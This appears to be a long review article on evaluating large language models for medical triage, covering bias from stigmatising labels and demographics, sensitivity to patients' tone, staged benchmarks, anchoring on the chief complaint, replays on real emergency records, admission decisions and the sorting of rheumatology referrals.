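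Few models always give the same answer to the same text, so an audit needs a control in which the model receives the identical text again. Suppose a model correctly recognises 1,000 emergencies. When researchers resubmit the cases unchanged, it misses 40. When they add the words "frequent visitor", it misses 110. The label then accounts for about 70 of the misses, or 7% of the cases. Without the control, the researchers would have put its effect at 11%. A stricter control adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the colour of the patient's coat, because any extra text might change an answer.

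### Labels in real patients' records

Philip Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, judged changes in models' answers against what later happened to real patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that the team took records from the emergency departments of Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient to prioritise. With neutral records, all three chose the one who later deteriorated in well over half of the pairs.

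The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to that patient's record, making 221,556 comparisons in total (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They counted a switch as harmful if the model moved away from choosing the patient who later got worse. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and both sets of records, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Both percentages are the highest for any combination of model and hospital.

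Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. This result also serves as a control, because if adding any text at all were enough to cause harmful switches, these details should have caused them too.

Stigmatising descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the descriptions differed in facts as well as tone, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tone alone. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today has a higher risk of overdose and infection than someone stable on treatment, which is a medical reason to raise the patient's priority. Lowering that patient's priority is arguably a worse failure than reacting to insulting language.

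The design can also detect small effects, because when two patients look equally ill, a slight effect can reverse the choice. On a five-level scale, the same effect might leave both patients at level 3. Because the researchers gave the label to a patient they knew would deteriorate, a label that lowers priority could only do harm. The study therefore shows that the label can lower the priority of the patient who is in danger, but not how much weight, if any, a model should give to frequent visits across all patients.

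In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated tone from fact more cleanly, though they studied treatment rather than triage. They wrote one case each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced neutral phrases with ones expressing doubt, blame or contempt, without changing vital signs or laboratory results. For example, they changed a statement that a man "still has 10/10 pain" to one that he "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10.

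Nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to choose less intensive treatment when the patient's notes contained stigmatising language. One stigmatising sentence was enough to shift the results, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment, while the patient's name, age, gender and race had far less. Longer reasoning reduced the effect of the stigmatising language but did not remove it. Having a model rewrite the note in neutral terms before deciding worked less well, which suggests that models often fail to detect the language that influences them.

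Huang and colleagues scored how intensive the treatment was, not whether it was right. For knee pain, an answer earned full marks by both ordering an MRI scan and referring the patient to a surgeon, though many doctors would reasonably do only one or neither. The thousands of answers come from only four underlying cases, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in other illnesses. Still, they support Jarrett's finding that a clinician's description of a patient can matter more than the patient's race.

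### Why studies disagree about race and sex

Other audits did find demographic effects. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took the records of 190 real emergency patients and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They then asked seven models to give each version an ESI level. Race had a significant effect in five of the models and sex in three. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, giving Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower level means more urgent.

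In Lee and colleagues' results, white men had the lowest priority, alone or tied, in three of the seven models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect. But Lee and colleagues write that every model showed bias and that white men consistently had the lowest priority. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) also found that models over-triaged marginalised groups when the clinical content stayed the same. Both results contrast with the usual pattern in human triage, where Black patients are more likely to be under-triaged.

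Race can also affect triage without appearing in the text. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added sentences about 32 circumstances, such as insurance and housing, to 220 patients' records, with a favourable and an unfavourable version of each. GPT-4o-mini gave the two versions significantly different ESI levels for three-quarters of the circumstances. For example, it treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than Black patients of similar acuity to arrive by ambulance, so a model that is not given a patient's race could still favour white patients.

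However, some of the added sentences were relevant to medical care or safety. One said that the patient had left hospital within the past two weeks, and another that the patient feared a partner. In other cases, both versions moved the level in the same direction. Zhang attributes this to the model reacting to particular words regardless of their meaning. But adding any sentence could have the same effect, and the comparison with the original record can't separate the two explanations.

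Studies disagree about the effects of race and sex partly because they tested different models. The clearest demographic effects came from older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Huang and colleagues found small effects in models from 2025 and 2026. The size of the effects also depends on how a model answers. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank from 0.66 of a level to 0.23.

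The studies also counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted any difference between groups, so a model that rated Black patients as one level more urgent would show bias. The paired test counted harmful switches. When "Black" appeared in the record of the patient who later deteriorated, the same model would be more likely to choose that patient, so the test would record no harmful switch. A finding of no consistent harm is therefore compatible with the over-triage that Omar and colleagues found.

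Statistical power explains more of the difference. Testing the same patient in 12 versions can reveal very small effects if they are consistent. The effect of race on Llama 3.1 70B was statistically significant, but its average levels for the 12 groups differed by no more than 0.06, equivalent to moving one patient in 17 by a single level. A small test can miss much larger effects. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 written cases. If race changed 5% of a model's answers, a test of that size would find about two changes on average, and none one time in ten.

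### Changes in a patient's tone

Patients' messages vary in ways that have little to do with how ill they are. Some people make typing errors, some play down their symptoms and others exaggerate. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians to see whether wording changes that affect a model also affect an expert. It builds on *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), in which some of the same researchers tested changes of style, including typing errors.

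In the newer study, GPT-4o rewrote cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The changes of tone were slight. One added the word "really" to a woman's post about her arms hurting when she sneezed. Five models and ten physicians then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

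On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. The physicians had a small advantage, because their own votes helped to decide the correct answers. To measure the effect of rewriting, the researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points averaged over the four kinds of rewrite:

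| | Manage at home | Needs a visit | Needs a test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians look steady partly because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' majority view did not change. The differences between models are more informative. Qwen began about as accurate as the physicians but lost far more accuracy than GPT-4o, so a good score on tidy text doesn't guarantee a good score on messier text. MedGemma's accuracy changed little but was the lowest to begin with, at 74.2%.

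The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. Changes of tone may therefore send people to clinics when they could have stayed at home, whereas the labels in Jarrett's study lowered the priority of sick patients. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that a rewrite was clinically neutral. A patient who writes that something "really" hurts may be in more pain. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

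### Asking before advising

Staged tests check for the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer when new evidence should change it, or answers before it has enough evidence. For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) turned real medical questions and consultations into 500 cases with up to three stages. At each stage, a model reads everything the patient has disclosed so far and replies in free text. GPT-5.5 then classifies the reply as one of four actions: asking for more information, recommending self-care or monitoring, recommending non-urgent care, or recommending urgent care.

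One opening message reads "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The right action is to ask questions and add a brief safety warning. ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, explained some common causes, and put its questions at the end. Much of this advice was sound, but a dizzy person would have had trouble finding the next step.

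The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases, once with the patient's text alone and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives the average share of stages at which the models chose the right action:

| Right action | Stages | Patient's text alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
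| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

When models should have asked a question, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment. That advice might end a real conversation before the patient mentioned the symptom that mattered. The instruction made models more likely to recommend care, which helped patients who needed an appointment but increased over-triage of those who could have stayed at home.

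Individual models differed in whether they more often recommended too much care or too little. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care at 56.9% of the stages where only questions or self-care were needed. Gemini Pro recommended professional care at 14.6% of those stages but failed to recommend it at 63.7% of the stages that called for it.

The test probably understates how often models ask questions. It limited replies to about 225 words, so a reply that leaves its questions until last, like the one about dizziness, could be cut off before asking them. Up to 14.3% of replies without the instruction may have reached the limit. With the instruction, at most 4.0% did, and the models still asked questions at only a third of the stages that required them, so cut-off replies can't explain most of the failure.

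CARE-Bench's reference standard is weaker than one set by a panel of physicians. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and their correct actions, a doctoral student in public health checked those flagged as doubtful, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. Two people audited 120 of GPT-5.5's classifications and agreed with 95% and 85% of them. The patient discloses the same facts whatever the model asks, so the benchmark can't test whether a model asks good questions.

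### Fixing on the chief complaint

A nurse's triage interview usually opens with the chief complaint, the main reason the patient gives for coming. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how six models use the information that follows. They generated 425 conversations between nurses and patients from real emergency records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model gave an ESI level after the first four turns, which contained the chief complaint, and again at four later points.

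When the models read the completed record, their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.59 and 0.70 on weighted kappa. Every model scored lower at every point in the generated conversations. Most had about reached their peak accuracy after four turns, and Claude Opus 4.6 and the larger Qwen model got worse as the conversation went on.

The researchers next removed the first four turns of the conversations, which changed the score by 0.02 to 0.21, and the effect lasted through later turns. Removing turns from the middle made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the opening to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models reached it. This recovery complicates the paper's description of the fault as anchoring, which usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. The models seem to rely on the complaint wherever it appears, although shuffling the turns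 also affected their scores.

In an invented example of this failure, a man says his shoulder aches and the model assigns level 3. Several turns later, the nurse records that he is sweating and has very low blood pressure. He now needs immediate treatment, but the model stays at level 3. The models in the study put most patients at level 2 or 3 throughout, so they could also make the opposite error and leave someone with a trivial problem at level 3 after the interview had ruled out anything serious.

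Srirag and colleagues let models and three expert clinicians decide for themselves when they had heard enough to choose a level. Most models chose a quarter or half of the way through the turns after the opening, while the clinicians generally waited longer. On the same 50 generated conversations, the clinicians' kappas were 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28, and the two smallest models scored close to zero. The clinicians' results show that the conversations contained enough information to choose the right level.

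The models could find much of that information when asked for it directly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 listed warning signs from the later turns, and both identified the same 3.8 signs per conversation on average at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5. Yet as the conversations continued, the probability that four open models assigned to the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models extract the evidence but fail to combine it into a decision. Growing overconfidence could also contribute, because a model that assigns more probability to its early, wrong answer has less left for the right one.

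With the instruction, accuracy in CARE-Bench was higher at the final stage (73.9%) than across all stages (58.4%), but this doesn't necessarily contradict the triage results. The right action in CARE-Bench changes from stage to stage. Early on it is mostly to ask for information, which the models did worst, so the final stage is easier whether or not they use new information well. In the triage conversations the correct level never changes, so a rising score would have been evidence that the models had used the new information.

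Longer reasoning, a prompt to plan before answering, and a majority vote over five answers are common remedies, but they slightly improved two of the smaller models and made the other four worse. Giving a model the nurse's completed record helped, but the nurse had already chosen which questions to ask and which answers to write down.

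## Emergency department triage replayed on real records

In record replay, researchers give a model the records of past patients and compare its answers with what staff decided or what happened next. These records contain the mix of complaints and the gaps in documentation that staff face every day. A replay can also cover tens of thousands of patients without putting any of them at risk.

In the largest replays, most models agreed only moderately with the triage levels staff had assigned. Low agreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong, because researchers disagree about what counts as the correct level for a past case.

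### What counts as the right answer

Researchers have judged the models' answers against three reference standards, which can conflict: the level the nurse or doctor assigned at the time, the view of an expert panel that rereads the record, and the patient's later course, such as admission to intensive care or death.

Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives with chest pain and normal vital signs. The triage nurse assigns level 3. Two senior nurses who later review the record choose level 2, which is more urgent, because chest pain at his age can mean a heart attack. His tests are normal, and he goes home four hours later with tablets for indigestion. A model that assigns level 2 has over-triaged him if it is judged against the triage nurse's level or the outcome, but not if it is judged against the senior nurses' level.

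The triage level a nurse assigned at the time is easy to obtain for thousands of patients, but Sax and colleagues judged about a third of nurses' levels to be wrong. Scoring a model against those levels would reward it for repeating the nurses' errors and penalize it for correcting them. A panel can correct the errors, but its time is expensive, so panels usually review hundreds of records rather than thousands.

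Outcomes depend less on opinion, but good care changes them. A woman with a severe allergic reaction who gets adrenaline within minutes may go home the same evening, leaving a record that resembles that of a minor case. A model that would have left her in the waiting room could then be scored as correct. Admission is a particularly imprecise measure of urgency because it also depends on free beds and on whether anyone at home can look after the patient.

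### Agreement with the staff on duty

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received each patient's complaint, vital signs and other details that nurses had entered at triage. The models' weighted kappa against the nurses' ESI levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Models reached the top of that range, which is close to the agreement reported between human raters, only with a prompt that set out the triage decision step by step. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting mattered more than the choice or size of model.

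The department also had to decide whether each patient belonged there or in an urgent care practice. No model's agreement with the nurses on this decision exceeded a kappa of 0.30. The models were also overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.10 to 0.36. In 23% of cases, answers varied substantially across repeated runs. The study covered only walk-in patients, so it is weaker evidence about the very sick patients who arrive by ambulance.

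Giving a model triage rules can make its ratings more consistent but less accurate. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a triage tool on 10,030 records from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. The version with added rules matched the recorded Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level in 42.8% of cases, against 57.5% for the version without them. In a separate test on 40 cases, adding the rules made the tool give each case the same ESI level on all 20 runs.

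The better version under-triaged 13.1% of patients overall but 67.1% of level 1 patients. It put nearly all of those at level 2, which means urgent care but not the immediate treatment level 1 requires. The version with rules put 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3 or below, where they could face a long wait. Even the better version under-triaged 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints, so strokes and similar emergencies may be another weak point.

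### Triage, clinic and admission in Thessaloniki

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a Greek university hospital between June 2024 and July 2025. For each visit, the models chose an ESI level, one of 15 destinations within the hospital, and whether to admit the patient. The reference standard was the decision of the hospital's physicians, 25 of whom had done the triage.

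The kappas for four of the models were:

| Model | Triage level (weighted) | Destination | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 0.615 | about 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 0.597 | about 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 0.619 | about 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 0.229 | under 0.10 |

DeepSeek was best at triage and Claude at admission, so a hospital could not use the models' scores on one task to choose a model for the other. DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same weighted kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians' triage level exactly in 59.4% of cases and Gemini in 43.6%. On average, each of the seven models assigned more urgent levels than the physicians did.

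The models chose destinations well when the complaint pointed to a part of the body and poorly when the choice depended on severity. Nedos and colleagues measured this with the F1-score, which combines the share of a clinic's patients that the model sent there with the share of its referrals there that were correct (1 is perfect). Claude scored 0.87 for ophthalmology but 0.19 for the shock room, which takes critically ill patients, and 0.24 for the fast track, which takes minor cases. It sent many of these patients to internal medicine instead. It scored 0.02 for orthopaedics, but the hospital has no orthopaedic department and treats few orthopaedic patients. The prompt listed orthopaedics as an option without this information.

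These results exclude invalid answers, such as the names of clinics that do not exist. DeepSeek gave the most, for 3,794 patients (9.6% of the total). Those patients would still need a triage level in a working department, so staff would see somewhat lower agreement than the published figures.

### Choosing the sicker of two patients

Some researchers ask the model which of two patients is more urgent instead of having it assign one of the five levels. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 this way on 10,000 pairs of adults with different ESI levels at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4 read each patient's history, without vital signs, and picked the patient with the more urgent level in 89% of pairs. On 500 pairs that a resident physician also judged, GPT-4 scored 88% and the resident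 86%.

The sample had equal numbers of every combination of levels, including easy ones such as level 1 against level 5. When the results were weighted to match the mix of levels in the hospital's records, GPT-4's accuracy was 83%. The histories also came from notes that emergency physicians wrote after triage, so they could contain facts that the triage nurse never had.

A later UCSF study used a newer model and found lower accuracy in children. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) paired 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals, and GPT-5-mini chose the child with the more urgent ESI level 73% of the time. Half of the pairs compared a level 3 child with a level 4 child, and the model was right in 65% of these. It also tended to choose the younger child as more urgent. In pairs of an infant and a teenager, it was right 89% of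 the time when the infant was more urgent, but only 52% when the teenager was.

Narang and colleagues then used the children's outcomes as the reference standard. In pairs where hospital staff admitted only one child, the nurses' ESI levels identified that child 91% of the time and the model did so 85% of the time. The model did at least as well as the ESI at identifying the child who spent longer in intensive care or died within 30 days, although the comparison of deaths had only 217 pairs.

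The comparison also makes the ESI look more useful than it is, because the two patients in every pair had different levels. In a real waiting room, many patients share level 3, and the ESI does not rank them.

### Scoring by outcome in Hong Kong

A smaller study scored the same answers against both an expert panel and patients' outcomes. Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital in 2023. One version worked from the triage note and the definitions of the triage levels. The other also looked up relevant sections of the local triage guideline and similar cases among 3,000 of the hospital's visits from 2024 (retrieval-augmented generation).

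Two senior nurses set the panel's levels from the information available at triage, and a third settled disagreements. The retrieval version had a weighted kappa of 0.90 with the panel, compared with 0.80 for the plain version. The two nurses had a kappa of 0.89 with each other. Past cases helped most at levels 3 and 4, where the guideline leaves more to judgement.

For the 226 patients with follow-up, Wong also defined three outcome tiers:

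- **Tier 1** (13 patients): signs of life-threatening illness, emergency surgery or a similar intervention, or death.
- **Tier 2** (117 patients): admission to hospital or substantial treatment, such as intravenous drugs.
- **Tier 3** (96 patients): none of these.

Hong Kong's scale also runs from 1 to 5, and patients at levels 4 and 5 wait much longer than the rest. The main errors were therefore putting a tier 1 or tier 2 patient at level 4 or 5, and putting a tier 3 patient at levels 1 to 3.

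| | Original nurses | Plain model | Retrieval version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 patients placed too low | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Tier 2 patients placed too low | 13 of 117 | 8 of 117 | 6 of 117 |
| Tier 3 patients placed too high | 18 of 96 | 30 of 96 | 19 of 96 |
| Weighted harm per 100 patients | 19.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

The harm index counts 5 points for each tier 1 patient placed too low, 2 for each tier 2 patient placed too low, and 1 for each tier 3 patient placed too high. The plain model does not beat the nurses with these weights, but it would if each tier 2 patient placed too low counted for 3 points, because it placed fewer of those patients too low than the nurses did. The retrieval version would beat the nurses at either weight.

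The study is too small to settle how the retrieval version compares with the nurses. In a case-by-case comparison, their difference in harm could easily be due to chance. Tier 1 had only 13 patients, so finding no errors there is compatible with a true miss rate of about one in five. The tiers also aren't wholly independent of triage, because very abnormal vital signs could place a patient in tier 1, and the triage nurse had seen many of the same signs. Still, the results suggest that retrieving local guidelines and cases can reduce over-triage without increasing missed cases.

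### Who gets into the sample

A sample of real records can still be unrepresentative. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) required both structured data and a recording of the triage conversation for each visit. Only 657 of the 73,236 visits to a hospital in Lille over seven months (0.9%) had both. Fewer than ten nurses had volunteered to record their interviews, and recording was probably easier when the department was calm. The sample included four patients at the most urgent level. Its patients were less urgent on average than the rest, but a larger share of them were admitted to hospital (15.5% against 12.3%).

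Even a perfect result on these patients would be little evidence of how a system would perform on a crowded night with several critical arrivals. The best system in the study combined FlauBERT, a small French language model, with a conventional classifier, rather than using an LLM that answers in text. The researchers trained it on 526 of the 657 patients.

Lansiaux reports that this system matched an expert panel's level in 90% of cases. Its accuracy was 100% on the training patients but about 50% on the 131 held back for testing. Combining the two groups gives almost exactly 90%, so the 90% figure probably includes patients the system was trained on. About 50% is the better estimate of its accuracy on new patients.

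The study's figures for nurses are doubtful too. The nurses' weighted kappa with the panel was only 0.08, and half of their triage levels were reportedly more than one step from the panel's. Half would be about 330 patients, but elsewhere the paper gives the number as 47. The claim that the system outperformed the nurses therefore has little support.

Other replays leave patients out in less obvious ways. The Hong Kong outcome analysis excluded ten patients who left before anyone saw them, and some of them may have left because their triage level meant a long wait.

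### Admit or send home

The decision to admit can cost a bed if the answer is wrong in one direction and a life if it is wrong in the other. An early test, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, gave GPT-4-turbo and a resident physician the history and physical examination from UCSF emergency notes. The reference standard was whether the hospital had admitted the patient. In a sample of 1,000 visits with the usual share of admissions, the results were:

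| | Missed admissions | Unnecessary admissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident physician | 87 | 79 | 83% |
| GPT-4-turbo, simplest prompt | 1 | 568 | 43% |
| GPT-4-turbo, most accurate prompt | 6 | 417 | 58% |
| Admit everyone | 0 | 762 | 24% |

Williams and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-turbo was too cautious and performed worse than the resident physician. But with its most accurate prompt, the model did better than the resident if a missed admission is counted as more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary one. Even so, few hospitals could have used it, because it would have admitted 649 of the 1,000 patients, when the hospital had admitted 238.

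Some of the resident's 87 misses reflect a lack of information rather than poor judgement. The doctors who made the original decisions could examine the patient and wait for test results, while the resident had only part of a note.

Later models differ in whether they lean towards admission. In the Greek study, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians had admitted, so it would have sent most of them home. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of admitted patients but only 57% of those who went home. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, identifying roughly 75% of admitted patients and 76% of those who went home. Staff who are warned that "language models over-admit", which was true of GPT-4-turbo in 2024, could overlook the opposite error in another model.

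Researchers have also begun to evaluate discharge decisions by what happened to patients afterwards. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with conventional statistical models trained on each hospital's own data. The task was to predict which patients discharged from the emergency department at two American hospital systems would return and need admission within nine days, as about 1% did.

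At Weill Cornell in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked patients by risk slightly better than the best conventional model (0.746 against 0.723, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789 and a simple regression scored 0.799, a difference that chance could explain. The regression needed only structured data and ran in about a millisecond per patient. Liu and colleagues think that Vanderbilt's structured data already contained most of the useful information, so an LLM could add little from the notes.

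The LLMs first summarised each visit and then estimated the risk. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical detail that the record did not support, usually a medical condition. A discharge doctor who read such a summary to understand a risk score could be misled even when the score was reasonable.

Asking a model whether a patient should be admitted predicted returns poorly. A prompt adapted from the 2024 UCSF work scored 0.672 at Weill Cornell and 0.610 at Vanderbilt. The scores were low partly because whether a patient should be admitted is a different question from whether they will return. Some patients return with a new illness that no one could have foreseen, and the return rate does not measure unnecessary admissions.

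### Missed cases against false alarms

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage to estimate what the software would change in practice. They projected that, for every 10,000 emergency visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses than conventional triage but produce 45 to 120 more false escalations. The increase could range from slightly more than one to ten false escalations for each extra critical illness caught. Anyone who thinks a missed critical illness is more than ten times as bad as a false escalation would accept that trade-off anywhere in the range.

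The projection was calculated from assumed rates of illness and assumed cut-offs, not from changes observed in a hospital. It also covers machine learning in general, much of which predicts risk from structured data, so it can't be read as a forecast for chatbots. The reviewers pooled only four studies of critical illness or deterioration in adults, and the results varied widely between them. The pooled figure measures how well the models rank patients by risk. As Ashour and El-Banna point out, it doesn't show whether the models beat staff at the cut-off a hospital would use.

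### What the records leave out

In a replay, as in a single-message written test, the model cannot get more information from the patient. If the nurse did not record whether a headache came on suddenly, the model has to choose a triage level without that information.

In other ways replay makes the task easier, because the nurse has already done the interview. The models Srirag and colleagues tested did best on completed records. The tools Heerschap and colleagues tested are meant for patients to use directly, but the detailed part of the evaluation used cases from hospital records, with a typical history of 332 words. Few people with chest pain would type that much or know which details to include.

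Even missing data in a record can reveal what staff thought. In Thessaloniki, physicians usually skipped a full set of vital signs only when a patient was clearly not very ill, so a model could infer from the missing numbers that the case was minor without assessing the symptoms. A clinician's wording can also mislead a model, as the "frequent visitor" label did in Jarrett's experiment.

Replay also cannot show how a different triage level would have affected the patient. In Hong Kong, the retrieval version left six tier 2 patients in the slow stream, compared with 13 for the nurses. Patients in that stream typically waited about four hours, compared with about half an hour at level 3. The records do not show whether a shorter wait would have changed those patients' outcomes, or who would have waited longer in their place.

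## Sorting specialist referrals by urgency and destination

Unlike an emergency department, a specialist clinic sorts letters about patients who are at home and may wait months for an appointment. If the clinic misjudges a letter, its staff won't see the patient getting worse.

### How a referral queue works

When a family doctor refers a patient to a clinic, someone there, often a senior specialist, decides from the letter whether the clinic should see the patient, which team should do it and how soon. *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2024) describes how community mental health teams in the UK can accept a referral, pass it to a more specialised team, or reject it because it contains too little information.

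Suppose a family doctor writes to a specialist clinic about a 72-year-old woman with a new headache and a jaw that aches when she chews. She may have giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The clinic could wrongly mark the letter "routine", send it to a headache service with its own queue, or reject it. It could also ask her doctor for a blood test result before deciding. This is often sensible, but her doctor may not see the request for a week. During that week the clinic has made no decision that could be counted as an error, and its waiting list may look one patient shorter.

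Wrongful rejections are hard to study because rejected patients drop out of the data. *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces* tested whether models could identify the team that had accepted a patient, so it used only accepted referrals. This kind of test can detect letters sent to the wrong team, but it can't detect patients whom every team rejected.

Most research on sorting referrals has used older text-analysis software. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covered five years of research up to February 2024 and found ten studies that compared such software with human triage. Only one tool was in live use, at a hospital in Chile where staff could use it to correct human misclassifications. LLMs have since been tested in a trial of a referral chatbot and used in a tool that screens surgical patients at Stanford.

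### Twenty-three models and twenty rheumatology letters

*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) tested 23 models on 20 letters that a rheumatologist wrote to resemble real ones from Australian family doctors. The models had to choose among five categories: emergency (seen within a day), hyper-urgent (a week), urgent (a month), semi-urgent (three months) and routine (a year).

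Four rheumatologists first sorted the 20 letters independently, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa 0.60), and then settled on a consensus. For eight letters, they accepted either of two neighbouring categories. Each model was given every letter three times with a simple prompt and three times with a detailed one, for a total of 2,760 answers. A model got credit for a letter if at least two of its three answers matched the consensus.

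The simple prompt listed the categories and asked for the one that let the patient safely wait as long as possible. The detailed prompt added instructions to reason step by step, a description of what counts as urgent, and examples of conditions for most categories. It made the models much more alike:

| | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in accuracy between models | 0.014 | 0.003 |
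| Correlation between accuracy and model size | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Correlation between accuracy and cost | 0.42 | 0.11 |

With the detailed prompt, a model's typical distance from the average score fell from about 12 percentage points to between five and six, or from more than two letters to about one. Weaker models improved most. Roberts suggests that a model with a simple prompt has to supply both the medical reasoning and the clinic's policy, and that larger models can supply more of both. The detailed prompt supplies the policy, so small models score closer to large ones. The triage guideline in *ALLMTS* helped a model in the same way.

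The best models matched the consensus on 18 of the 20 letters. Roberts concludes that a clinic may not need the most expensive model, which is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. With only 23 models, the 95% interval for the correlation with cost under the detailed prompt ran from −0.35 to 0.53, which includes the 0.42 found with the simple prompt.

The examples in the detailed prompt may also have made the test easier, because 17 of the 20 letters shared a diagnosis or other broad concept with an example. Roberts points out that in five cases, following the closest example would have given the wrong urgency. For instance, a swollen joint that looked like gout was an emergency because the clinic still had to rule out infection. That leaves about a dozen letters for which matching the diagnosis to an example could have given the right answer. A clinic's real letters would probably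 include more conditions the examples don't cover.

Even with the detailed prompt, some models under-triaged patients, including some models that scored well overall. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because Roberts told the models to make patients wait as long as possible without risking serious harm. The prompt also gave no example of a hyper-urgent case, so the models had less help separating patients who could wait a week from those who could wait a month.

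Roberts recommends that any working system lean towards over-triage, that clinicians review the most urgent categories, and that under-triage be audited continuously. The audit matters most for patients like the woman with the headache, because no clinician would check her letter if the model marked it "routine".

### A rationing policy in the prompt

The detailed prompt included the instruction "Be ruthless in completely ignoring pain severity, psychological or social impacts". This is a decision about who should wait, and it cannot be made on medical knowledge alone. A man who can't sleep and has lost his job because of hip osteoarthritis gets the same category as a man whose knee aches on the stairs, and both can wait up to a year.

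The policy is defensible. Specialist appointments are scarce, a delay can blind a patient with inflamed arteries, and Roberts says that the prompt reflects what Australian clinics expect. If pain moved patients up the queue, family doctors might also start to emphasise it in every letter. But many patients would think that a year of severe pain should raise a patient's priority, and another clinic could reasonably agree.

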